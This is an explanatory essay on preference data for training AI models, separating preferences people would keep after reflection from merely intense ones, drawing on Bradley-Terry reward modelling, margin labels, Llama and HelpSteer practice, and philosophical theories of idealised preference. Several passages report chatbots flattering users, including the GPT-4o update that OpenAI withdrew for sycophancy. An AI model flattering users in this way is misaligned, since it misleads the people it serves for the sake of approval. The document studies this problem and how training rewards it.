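# Telling reflectively stable preferences from merely intense ones in preference data

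## What preference data record, and how intensity differs from reflective stability

Preference data record which of two or more options a person chose or rated higher. AI developers use them to train models of what people want, and most often collect them by showing someone two chatbot replies and asking which is better. For example, a user asks whether a business plan is any good. Reply A calls the plan inspired, while reply B politely points out that nobody would pay for the product. An annotator (a person hired to compare replies) picks A and ticks "much better". A week later, she thinks about the kind of advice she would want and wishes she had picked B.

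When she first answered, she did like reply A much more, and her tick reported that accurately. But the developer probably wanted to know which reply she would stand behind after thinking it over. The stored record of her tick looks exactly like the record of a choice she would never take back.

### What a record contains and who produces it

In its simplest form, a preference record contains a prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth, because people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and reasonable annotators may disagree.

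Many annotators answer on a finer scale than "A or B". *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the main training method that uses these records), describes five-point scales that run from A being much better, through a tie, to B being much better, and an early eight-point scale with no tie. In the eight-point case, the developers reduced each answer to A or B before training, so the model may never be trained on ratings such as "much better", which are called margin labels. Lambert also points out that the winner need not be a good answer in any absolute sense, since it only beat the alternative shown. If both replies flatter the user, a flattering reply wins whatever the annotator thinks of flattery.

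According to Lambert, professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular language models, usually through specialist vendors. Companies also collect votes from ordinary users, with thumbs-up buttons or side-by-side replies, and some use AI models or automatic checks to judge replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three public datasets that put people in different positions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. The votes in Chatbot Arena come from real users of an open platform. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four replies. The difference matters for regret because a crowdworker playing the user never acts on the advice, and so never finds out, as a real user may, that it was bad.

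Developers usually can't check whether an annotator changed her mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to analysis typically include the prompt, the replies, the label and often a timestamp, but not reliably a rater ID. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used datasets.

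### How a reward model learns from the records

A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, the reward, as an estimate of how much people would like that reply. Developers usually fit it to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of choice:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\Delta)}$$

Δ is the utility difference, here the reward of A minus the reward of B. Suppose the reward model gives the flattering reply 1.4 and the candid one 0.4. Then Δ = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person picks the flattering reply is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The chance is 0.88 at Δ = 2 and 0.5 at Δ = 0. Adding ten points to both scores changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference.

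In training, developers know the annotators' choices and look for scores that fit them. For each record they compute a penalty, −log P(winner over loser), and adjust the reward model to reduce the total penalty. Suppose the model at first scores the candid reply one point above the flattering one, which the annotator chose. It then gives her choice a probability of 0.27, and the penalty is 1.31. Once the model scores the flattering reply one point higher, the penalty falls to 0.31. Training on her record therefore raises the scores of flattering replies and lowers those of candid ones. Developers then tune the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

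For a single person, Δ can measure the strength of a preference. An annotator who would pick A 73 times in 100 has a Δ of about 1, and one who would pick it 99 times in 100 has a Δ of about 4.6. But reward models pool many people, most of whom see a given pair once. A Δ of 1 could come from 100 annotators who all share the same mild lean, or from 73 who would always pick A and 27 who would always pick B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such hidden groups, and that developers would need rankings of three or more replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions, and adds that these assumptions are often violated in practice. The Δ in a deployed reward model therefore mixes how much people care with how far they agree.

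Whichever it is, the formula has no term for what the annotator would say later or if she were better informed. It gives a choice she would retract within a week the same weight as one she would stand by for life.

### Intensity and reflective stability

Intensity is how strongly a person now favours one option over another, and "conviction" is how that strength feels. A preference is reflectively stable if the person would keep it after reflecting well, with relevant information and without confusion. Theories of idealisation disagree about what reflecting well involves, but the everyday sense is enough to separate the two ideas. The conditions for reflective stability mostly never come about. Even an annotator who has second thoughts after a week has met them only in part, since a week can also bring tiredness or somebody else's bad argument, and a later opinion isn't automatically better.

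The two properties can come apart in both directions:

| | The person would keep it after good reflection | The person would not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Refusing to betray a friend | A craving, or the wish to send a furious message |
| **Weak** | A mild settled taste, such as slightly preferring tea to coffee | An answer made up on the spot |

Intensity matches stability in the loyalty and the made-up answer but not in the craving or the tea, so developers can't rely on one as a stand-in for the other. Someone furious with a colleague may want to send the message more than anything else that afternoon, and be glad the next morning that the connection failed. The tea drinker hardly minds what she gets, but no fact or argument will change her taste. A developer who kept only strong answers would discard her answer.

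Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions start to favor different replies. In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, each reward depends on the rater's state at the time, and the reward model learns an average over those states. Collecting many labels will mostly cancel the effect of these states if they scatter around a neutral centre, but not if strain pushes most raters in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis. They include an audit plan but report no data showing that the effect occurs.

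Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence of made-up answers in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. On three occasions, one annotator rated the same stock greeting and offer of help, given in reply to "Hello", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on a hundred-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a non-attitude, an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question. The case also shows that a recorded rating can be a very poor measure of how strongly someone feels. If the dataset had held only the third rating, the annotator would have seemed to approve of the reply as strongly as the scale allows.

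### Does the flattering reply really win?

There is fairly strong experimental evidence that flattery can raise both people's ratings of a reply and their conviction that they are right, which makes conviction hard to use as a check on the ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, who read or chatted about a conflict with another person and got replies that either endorsed their side or did not. Participants rated the endorsing replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. These replies also left them more convinced that they were right, by about 25% in the experiment where people discussed a real conflict of their own. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and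 a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue talking to the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

None of this shows that people would later take their ratings back. The closest evidence for the annotator's change of heart comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 200 participants shopped for a product with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and the regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to keep or return the product, was 0.64. For a second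 chatbot, trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes, the average rating went from 3.69 to 3.71, and the regret rate was 0.23.

The first ratings of the two chatbots are almost the same, so anyone who had only those would have judged the chatbots equally good. A more precise measure of average satisfaction would not have separated them. The experiment still differs from the annotator's case, because participants gave the second rating in the same session, in response to a plain fact rather than after a week's thought, and the researchers had assigned them their requirements.

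OpenAI ran into the same problem with a live product, GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a further reward signal. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched it in April 2025, found the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw the update within days. The votes may not have been the only cause, because the update included several changes and OpenAI thinks their combined effect made the model more sycophantic.

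The pull toward agreement is weaker in stored preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features of human choices in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that the more agreeable reply won more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this gap comes from cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. More worryingly, when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, though it was −2.3 in Community Alignment. A user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also had mixed results. People found an assistant instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying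 than the alternatives, but assistants instructed to flatter did no better than the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Four candidate markers, and what to do with them

Since nobody can read reflective stability off a single choice, developers need a marker, an observable feature of a person's answers taken as a sign of a property that cannot be observed directly. There are four main candidates:

- Test-retest stability: the person gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again.
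- Persistence after a reflection prompt: the person keeps the answer after a request to think longer, give reasons or look at a conflict with another answer.
- Reversal under new information: the person changes the answer on learning something relevant, which counts against the stability of the first answer.
- Agreement between stated and revealed choices: what the person claims to want matches what the person picks in practice.

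With such a marker, the builders of a value-learning system (one that infers what people want from preference data) could weight the records, for instance by multiplying the penalty for a doubtful one by 0.2. They could also remove doubtful records, which is the same as giving them zero weight, or ask the annotator again, perhaps with a clearer question or with facts she lacked the first time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, improving the question where people assemble an answer on the spot, and training on the preferences that look genuine. Such choices have large effects. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the flipped verdicts make for a better reward model.

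A more basic worry is that a marker might only be detecting intensity. Someone who badly wants the flattering reply will probably choose it again tomorrow, and will probably shrug off a request to think it over. In an invented example, 100 records hold strong preferences, 90 of them reflectively stable, and another 100 hold weak preferences, 50 of them stable. Asked again, people repeat 90 of the strong answers and 60 of the weak ones, and within each group, repeating an answer is unrelated to its stability. Then 111 of the 150 repeated answers are stable (74%), against 29 of the 50 changed ones (58%). The retest looks like a useful marker, but a developer who already knew which preferences were strong would learn nothing more about stability from it.

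The central question about each of the four markers is whether, among people who favour an option equally strongly, those who show the marker would be more likely to keep the preference after good reflection. If not, weighting records by the marker is an indirect way of weighting them by strength, and it will favour the craving over the taste for tea.

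## What makes a preference idealised, and whether that differs in kind from strength

To ask whether an annotator would keep a preference after good reflection, developers need to know what counts as good reflection. Philosophers have worked on this mainly in theories of well-being, because getting what you want can fail to be good for you. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Measuring how much she wants the wedding would not reveal the incompatibility. Many philosophers therefore tie a person's good to an idealised preference, the one she would have under specified better conditions. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who let people fully acquainted with two options decide which was better. Later versions specify different conditions, so a preference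 can meet the standard in one version but not in another.

### Four sets of better conditions

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is the closest to something a person could actually do. The person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, at moments when they bear on what she wants, without anyone praising, scolding or bribing her. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. A man who hoards food because he went hungry as a child might lose the urge after reminding himself often enough that the shops are open. But he might not, and Brandt accepted that a desire no amount of information could remove is rational by his definition. Some desires will therefore count as rational only because they are hard to remove, and a sufficiently entrenched craving could be one of them.

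The economist John Harsanyi required more. He defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. The last condition deals directly with anger. The sender of the furious message might know every relevant fact and still want to send it. Harsanyi would set that wish aside because it came from fury, whereas Brandt could do so only if the facts made it fade. Both leave the person's own tastes in place, so neither would conclude that a tea drinker truly prefers coffee just because someone judged coffee better.

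Brandt and Harsanyi look at what the improved person would want. But improving someone also changes her situation, and she may then want different things for herself. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by treating the improved person as an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and faultless judgement about means to ends. He then asks what this improved person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell by introspection, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but might still want Lonnie to want them. For Railton, a person's good is, roughly, "what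 he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

The step from A+ back to A matters for preference data. Suppose the annotator who chose the flattering reply learned everything about the business plan. The candid reply would now tell her nothing new, so she might as well enjoy the flattery, but she would probably want her earlier, ignorant self to have read the candid one. So a developer who gives annotators the facts and asks which reply they like now may be asking about the wrong preference. On Railton's account, the developer should ask which reply they would want someone in their earlier position to get.

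Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and accurately as possible. Sobel points out that this doesn't require knowing every fact. Lonnie could learn enough by accurately imagining the afternoon after drinking the milk, without hearing the word "dehydration".

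| Account | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | How vividly and how often the person thinks of the available facts | Her temperament and conditioning, except where the facts dislodge them |
| Harsanyi | Her information, her care in reasoning and her state of mind | Her own basic tastes |
| Railton | The adviser's knowledge, reasoning and imagination | The position and constitution of the person advised |
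| Lewis | How fully and accurately she imagines the options | Her other beliefs and desires, except where imagining changes them |

These differences would affect what a developer does. Giving an annotator a fact sheet brings her slightly closer to meeting Harsanyi's conditions but helps much less with Lewis's. She would come closer to meeting Lewis's by living with the chatbot's advice for a month.

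### Strength, calm and endorsement

None of the four accounts lists strength among its conditions, and "strength" can mean more than one thing. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (2.3.4), David Hume warned against confusing a calm passion with a weak one, or a violent passion with a strong one. A violent passion agitates the person who has it, while a strong one governs what she does. A settled concern for her health may cause hardly any feeling and still keep her off cigarettes for forty years, while a rage can shake her and pass without her acting on it.

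Margin labels don't capture this distinction. An annotator who ticks "much better" may be reporting a brief, intense feeling or a preference she would act on every time. The utility difference Δ, estimated from one person's repeated choices, measures only how consistently she acts on a preference. But even a calm, strong preference can rest on a mistake. For example, someone might avoid a harmless food all her life because she believes it is poisonous.

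A desire can also be strong without the person's endorsement, as with the unwilling addict in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he takes the drug anyway. A record of his choices would show a large Δ in favour of the drug, year after year, even though he has thought about his addiction and hates it.

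His desire to refrain is probably the idealised one here, but endorsement can't be the whole test, because people also endorse or disown desires out of ignorance or shame. Someone might want to be rid of a harmless desire only because his neighbours disapprove of it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks why a desire about desires should outrank the desire it is about, when both are just desires.

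John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) requires both conviction and stability of the moral judgements that a theory of ethics should have to explain. Among other conditions, the person making the judgement must feel certain of it, and competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places. Rawls could throw away every doubtful judgement and still have plenty of material. A developer who applied both filters to preference data would discard a mild but stable taste for tea along with an intense but passing craving, and couldn't tell from a rejection whether the record lacked conviction or stability.

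### A difference in kind

On the simplest view, intensity and idealisation are separate facts about a person:

1. Intensity concerns what she favours now, and idealisation what she would favour under better conditions.
2. Two people can favour an option equally strongly now and differ in what they would favour under those conditions.
3. So no measurement of present strength, however precise, settles what someone's idealised preference is.

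Lonnie and another traveller could be two such people. The other traveller has the same craving, but he isn't dehydrated and digests milk well. Both have the same Δ, but they differ in the reflection shift δ, the change in Δ that reflection would cause. In an invented example, Δ is 3 in favour of milk for both men, and learning the facts about dehydration would shift Lonnie's by −5. His idealised utility difference is then 3 − 5 = −2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, he picks milk about 95 times in 100 now and would pick it about 12 times in 100 if he knew the facts. The other traveller has a δ of 0, so he would go on picking milk as often as he does now.

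I think this argument succeeds, but it leaves open whether intensity predicts which preferences survive reflection. Height and age are different kinds of thing, yet among children each predicts the other well. Whether intensity predicts reflective stability in the same way has to be settled with data rather than by definition.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why anyone should care about a preference that a person would have but doesn't. As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch compares idealisation with looking after a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, informing someone before consulting her preferences makes sense if they are a guide to some independent fact about what is good for her. But the theories in question hold that her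 preferences are what make things good for her, so there is no independent fact for them to track. Enoch concludes that defenders of these theories have a natural reason to rely on actual preferences, but that doing so gives hopeless results. They have no comparable reason to rely on idealised preferences, except that the results are better. He exempts theories that openly revise our ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel notes that many of the best-known idealising theories do this.

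Sobel's main reply is that a desire formed on false information isn't, in a sense, for the option as it really is. The woman wants to marry the man she imagines. Accurate information makes her desire more genuinely about its object, and anyone whose theory gives authority to desires has a reason within that theory to favour such desires. He compares this with finding out which ice cream someone likes best by cleansing her palate between tastes and varying the order, a test that can be designed without knowing in advance which flavour will win.

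Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. More recently, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as arguing that accounts of welfare need no idealisation.

Sobel's reply seems right about the sweetheart and the milk, where the person has a false belief about the thing. It does less to justify Harsanyi's requirement of a calm state of mind, because a furious man may know exactly what his message will do. Informing people and calming them down therefore need separate defences, which supports the philosopher Dale Dorsey's complaint that both critics and defenders of idealisation have missed how different its roles can be.

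A developer can leave open whether there is an independent fact about which reply is good for the annotator. Relevant information should usually help her find that fact if it exists, and if it doesn't, the information still helps her choose between the replies based on what they are actually like.

### A difference in degree

A rival view starts from what reflection has to work with:

1. Facts alone can't tell a person what to want.
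2. So when reflection overturns one of her preferences, it does so by way of something else she cares about.
3. The preference that gives way is the one with less behind it, counting both its own strength and the support it gets from her other commitments.
4. So the preferences that survive are those she holds most deeply, and being idealised means being far along that scale.

Lonnie's case fits this view surprisingly well. He strongly wants his stomach to settle, and learning about dehydration only shows him that milk would get in the way. His desire to feel better then outweighs his desire for milk, and nothing different in kind is involved. *The Primacy of the Passions* proposes a related view, that value consists in the order and structure that reflection and deliberation impose on desire.

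Two philosophers Sobel discusses also try to use only the desires people already have. Robert Noggle gives authority to the desires a person identifies with more strongly. Donald Hubin relies on her intrinsic desires, which are for things she wants for their own sake. If she gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. Enoch repeats his challenge to both philosophers, because they too need to explain why only some of her desires count.

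The taste for tea is a harder case for the degree view. It is weak, and nothing else in the drinker's life depends on it, but it survives reflection because nothing opposes it. The food hoarder's urge may instead survive because it withstands opposition from everything else he cares about. To cover both cases, "deeply held" would have to apply to a faint taste and to a compulsion, so it would mean only "likely to survive".

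Even so, the degree view is right about two things that matter for measurement. First, support from other commitments is different from intensity, and developers can partly observe it. An annotator who prefers candid replies about business plans, school essays and medical symptoms gives some evidence of a commitment behind each choice, which a single rating of "much better" can't provide. Second, strength gives a preference some protection, since a reflection shift of −2 overturns a preference with a Δ of 1 but not one with a Δ of 4. If shifts are no larger for strong preferences than for weak ones, strong preferences will survive more often, although strength and reflective stability remain distinct.

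### No settled preference underneath

Both views assume that the person already has a preference to reflect on. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. In the classic case, researchers offer people two bets of similar average value, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher selling price for the second, so their choices and prices imply opposite preferences.

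Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) turned this sort of finding against economists who hope to recover people's true preferences by stripping out their errors, a procedure they call preference purification. Their case comes down to this:

1. People's choices often depend on how someone presents the options.
2. Purification gives a single answer only if a coherent set of preferences lies behind those choices and errors have distorted it.
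3. A person can respond to the presentation without making any error of fact or logic.
4. So removing the errors needn't leave a single preference behind.

A diner might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows how both taste and how they affect his weight, and he reasons well. He finds whichever is in front more appealing. More information wouldn't reveal that he "really" prefers the cake, because he hasn't made a mistake that information could correct.

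This is a strong argument against assuming that an idealised preference lies behind every record, and it applies most clearly to non-attitudes. But it goes too far as a claim about all preferences, since the same diner would refuse a bowl of gravel wherever it was placed. Evidence that presentation affects some choices doesn't show how many others it would affect, or by how much.

People can also construct a preference while answering and then keep it. An annotator who has never thought about blunt advice may form her view while comparing two replies and hold it for the rest of her life. It may also be the view she would hold after any amount of further thought, so a developer who discarded every constructed answer could lose some reflectively stable preferences.

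### When reflection can end in different places

Even a person who starts from something definite might reach different conclusions by different routes. Railton thought there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change after a small change of belief, and that many such steps might add up to the preferences of A+. But this works only if the order of the steps doesn't matter in the end, which he admitted was a big "if".

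In earlier work, Sobel gave a reason to doubt that anyone could appreciate every option equally well. A person comparing all her possible first kisses would need an accurate impression of each. But after experiencing many of them, she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

Carlsmith takes the problem of order much further by imagining an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. Should good reflection include reading it? The altruist may see the novel as brainwashing before he reads it, but he would see it as insight afterwards. If he read it early, he would read everything else as an egoist, and might end up with quite different values than if he had read it last.

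It is also unclear whether more information would bring the routes together. Carlsmith also describes "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrored machines, and he can't explain its appeal to the ordinary Joe. Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he had gone through the same process. But this agreement is weak evidence that the process was good, because successful brainwashing can also leave people approving of having been brainwashed.

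A person left to choose her own way of reflecting may be undecided about that too, or may choose wrongly. Leaving the choice to her idealised self is circular, because who that self is depends on the way of reflecting chosen. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point decide which of their possible selves to listen to, and that facts about where they would end up don't settle that decision.

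He also considers a more tolerant response. His possible selves may disagree about a great deal, but none of the remotely plausible ones wants to spend his resources on eating bricks. This suggests a workable measure of reflective stability, which is the range of reasonable ways of reflecting that a preference would survive. The refusal to betray a friend might survive nearly all of them, and the wish to send the furious message very few. The measure comes in degrees, but they are degrees of agreement between ways of reflecting, so the taste for tea could score as high as loyalty. Any exact percentage would partly depend on who chose the ways of reflecting and how they weighted them, since no choice or weighting is privileged.

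### What a test can sample

An idealised preference is counterfactual, so developers can never observe one directly. They can observe what an annotator chooses after she reads a fact sheet, argues with a colleague or sleeps on the question, but each of these is only one path of reflection, and usually a short one. Her second answer shows at most the reflection shift on that path.

An invented example shows roughly how much this limits a test. Suppose half the records in a dataset contain robust preferences, which would survive every reasonable path, and half contain fragile ones, which would survive 70% of paths. If a developer tests each record along one path chosen at random, all the robust preferences and 70% of the fragile ones pass, so the robust share rises from 50% of the dataset to 59% of the passes. If the developer tests each record along three unrelated paths and keeps only those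 that pass every time, the share rises to 74%. Giving annotators the same prompt three times would probably achieve much less, because they would mostly repeat the same reasoning.

The test may also change what it is supposed to measure. Railton warned that surveying people's preferences, or even having them reflect on those preferences, tends to affect the preferences they express. Giving someone all the information that A+ has might alter her psychology in further ways. He thought this called for caution and a theory of the disturbance, but didn't justify scepticism. An annotator who has to write a paragraph defending her choice may become more attached to it as a result. Another who is told to think again may switch because she takes the request as a hint that she was wrong. Before reading either result as a sign of what good reflection would do, a developer would need to estimate the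 effect of the request itself, perhaps by asking some annotators to reconsider without giving them anything new to consider.

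## Margin labels and confidence ratings as measures of intensity

The simplest way to find out how strongly someone prefers a reply is to ask her. Developers ask two questions that are easy to confuse. The answer to "how much better is A?" is a margin label, and the answer to "how sure are you?" is a confidence rating. Neither question is about reflection, although a person's confidence might still predict whether she would change her mind.

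### Two questions that interfaces blur

Suppose an annotator compares two correct recipes for the same soup, and recipe A lists the ingredients in the order she will need them. She is certain that A is slightly better. The next two replies she compares give different doses of a medicine for a child. One dose must be badly wrong, so the right reply is much better than the other, but she is only fairly sure that reply A is right.

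| | Sure which reply is better | Unsure which reply is better |
|---|---|---|
| **Large difference** | A useful answer against gibberish | Two conflicting doses of a medicine |
| **Slight difference** | Two correct recipes, one better arranged | Two almost identical greetings |

The two answers can diverge widely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose she rates the better recipe half a point higher on her own scale and is 99% sure of it. In the medicine pair, the right answer is ten points better than the wrong one, and she gives A a 60% chance of being right. A's expected advantage is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, four times the advantage in the soup pair, though she is much less confident. Confidence is also the better guide to stability here, because looking up the dose could immediately reverse her choice, while hardly anything she might learn would reverse her choice of recipe.

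The Bradley-Terry formula can't separate how consistently a person chooses from how much she cares, because it has only one number for each comparison. If she picked one soup recipe over another 99 times in 100, and dose A of a medicine over another dose 60 times in 100, the difference in scores, Δ, would be 4.6 for the soup and 0.4 for the medicine. By that measure, her preference about the soup is more than ten times as strong, even though she hardly minds which recipe she gets.

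Rating scales often use one label for both weak preference and uncertainty. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the lowest label on the scale Meta used for the language model of that name was "negligibly better / unsure". An annotator who found two greetings equally good would tick it, and so might one who was comparing two answers about a drug dose and was afraid of choosing the wrong one.

### How a margin enters training

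The usual training penalty can be written −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ stands for the Bradley-Terry formula. To use margin labels, developers can subtract a margin m from the difference between the two rewards:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Take the annotator who chose the flattering reply, and suppose the reward model already scores it one point above the candid one. This is what different margins do to her record:

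| Margin m | Penalty at a gap of 1 | Reduction in penalty per extra point of gap, at first | Gap at which the penalty falls to 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 4 |

With a margin of 3, training pushes the two scores apart about three times as hard as it would with no margin. It also pushes for longer, because the flattering reply needs a four-point lead to lower the penalty to the level that a one-point lead would reach without the margin.

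Developers set the margin, m, in several ways. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter on preference data, an annotator scores the chosen reply 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a version that multiplies the margin by a coefficient to adjust its influence. The extension in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses the same m for every pair. A constant margin may help separate chosen replies from rejected ones, but it contains no information about how strongly annotators preferred one reply to the other.

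Confidence needs a different method, and the survey also describes one that trains on the probability of a preference instead of a plain win or loss. If the annotator gives dose A a 60% chance of being better, the penalty is lowest when A leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and training stops widening the gap there. Setting her margin to 0 would not do this, because the ordinary penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. A doubtful choice would still be treated as a plain win for A.

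### From Llama 2's margins to current practice

For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million comparisons on its four-label scale. It then trained reward models with no margins, with small margins (from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0), and with large margins (from 3 down to 0). The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which each helpfulness reward model scored the chosen reply higher.

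| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins raised overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and the large ones slightly reduced accuracy on pairs with the weakest label. They also pushed the reward scores toward two extremes. Meta noted that this could be a problem because later tuning of a chatbot can be sensitive to such shifts.

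The labels themselves were much more informative. Even with no margin, the reward model predicted 79% of the choices labelled "significantly better" but did little better than chance on those with the weakest label. Meta also found that annotators agreed with each other more often about the strongly labelled pairs. So the labels do measure something real, but it may be mostly how obvious the difference is to people in general. Someone who hates exclamation marks may have a strong preference that a model trained on other people's choices would fail to predict.

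*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because the gains from it diminished as the amount of data grew. Annotators still rated the strength of each preference, but the lowest label became "marginally better", so an annotator torn between two doses no longer had a label for being unsure. Meta now used the ratings as a filter, training on the pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarding pairs of similar replies. Llama 2's scheme kept a slight preference, such as the taste for tea, as a record with a small margin, but under Llama 3's it would never reach the reward model.

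Other developers have computed the margin instead of asking annotators for it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimates the strength of each preference from the scores of several reward models. Adding a margin based on this estimate to only the strongest preferences brought minor gains, because the replies in those pairs already differed a great deal. Adding a margin to all the data helped more. But a strength computed this way reflects how well the rest of the dataset predicts a choice, so it can't show that one annotator cared unusually much.

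In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) tried multiplying the loss by the margin instead of subtracting the margin from the reward difference. Annotators rated preferences as slight, ordinary or strong, which gave a margin m of 1, 2 or 3. The scaled loss is −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), so a strong preference has the same effect as three copies of a slight one. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies, the scaled loss scored 92.7, while the ordinary loss and the subtracted margin both scored 91.5. When all three started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss scored 93.7, the ordinary loss 92.7 and the subtracted margin 93.0.

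The choice between subtracting and multiplying can decide which reply wins. Suppose 60 annotators find the candid reply slightly better and 40 find the flattering one much better. With no margins, the best-fitting scores put the candid reply about 0.4 points ahead, and subtracting Llama 2's large margins leaves that lead almost unchanged. The scaled loss counts each of the flattering reply's supporters three times, giving it 120 votes to 60 and a lead of about 0.7 points. Letting the minority win would be right if the 40 had more at stake, but if they were only enjoying the praise, the developer would have trained the chatbot on preferences that people may take back.

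NVIDIA still used the scaled loss for its next dataset, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. For each comparison, they chose one of six levels, from "A much better" to "B much better", with no option for a tie, or marked that neither reply was valid. They also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

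According to the textbook, the most common practice is to reduce ratings to a winner and a loser, and no method of using their magnitude has become standard. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. How the leading companies use their margin labels is therefore mostly unknown.

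### What a margin label picks up besides intensity

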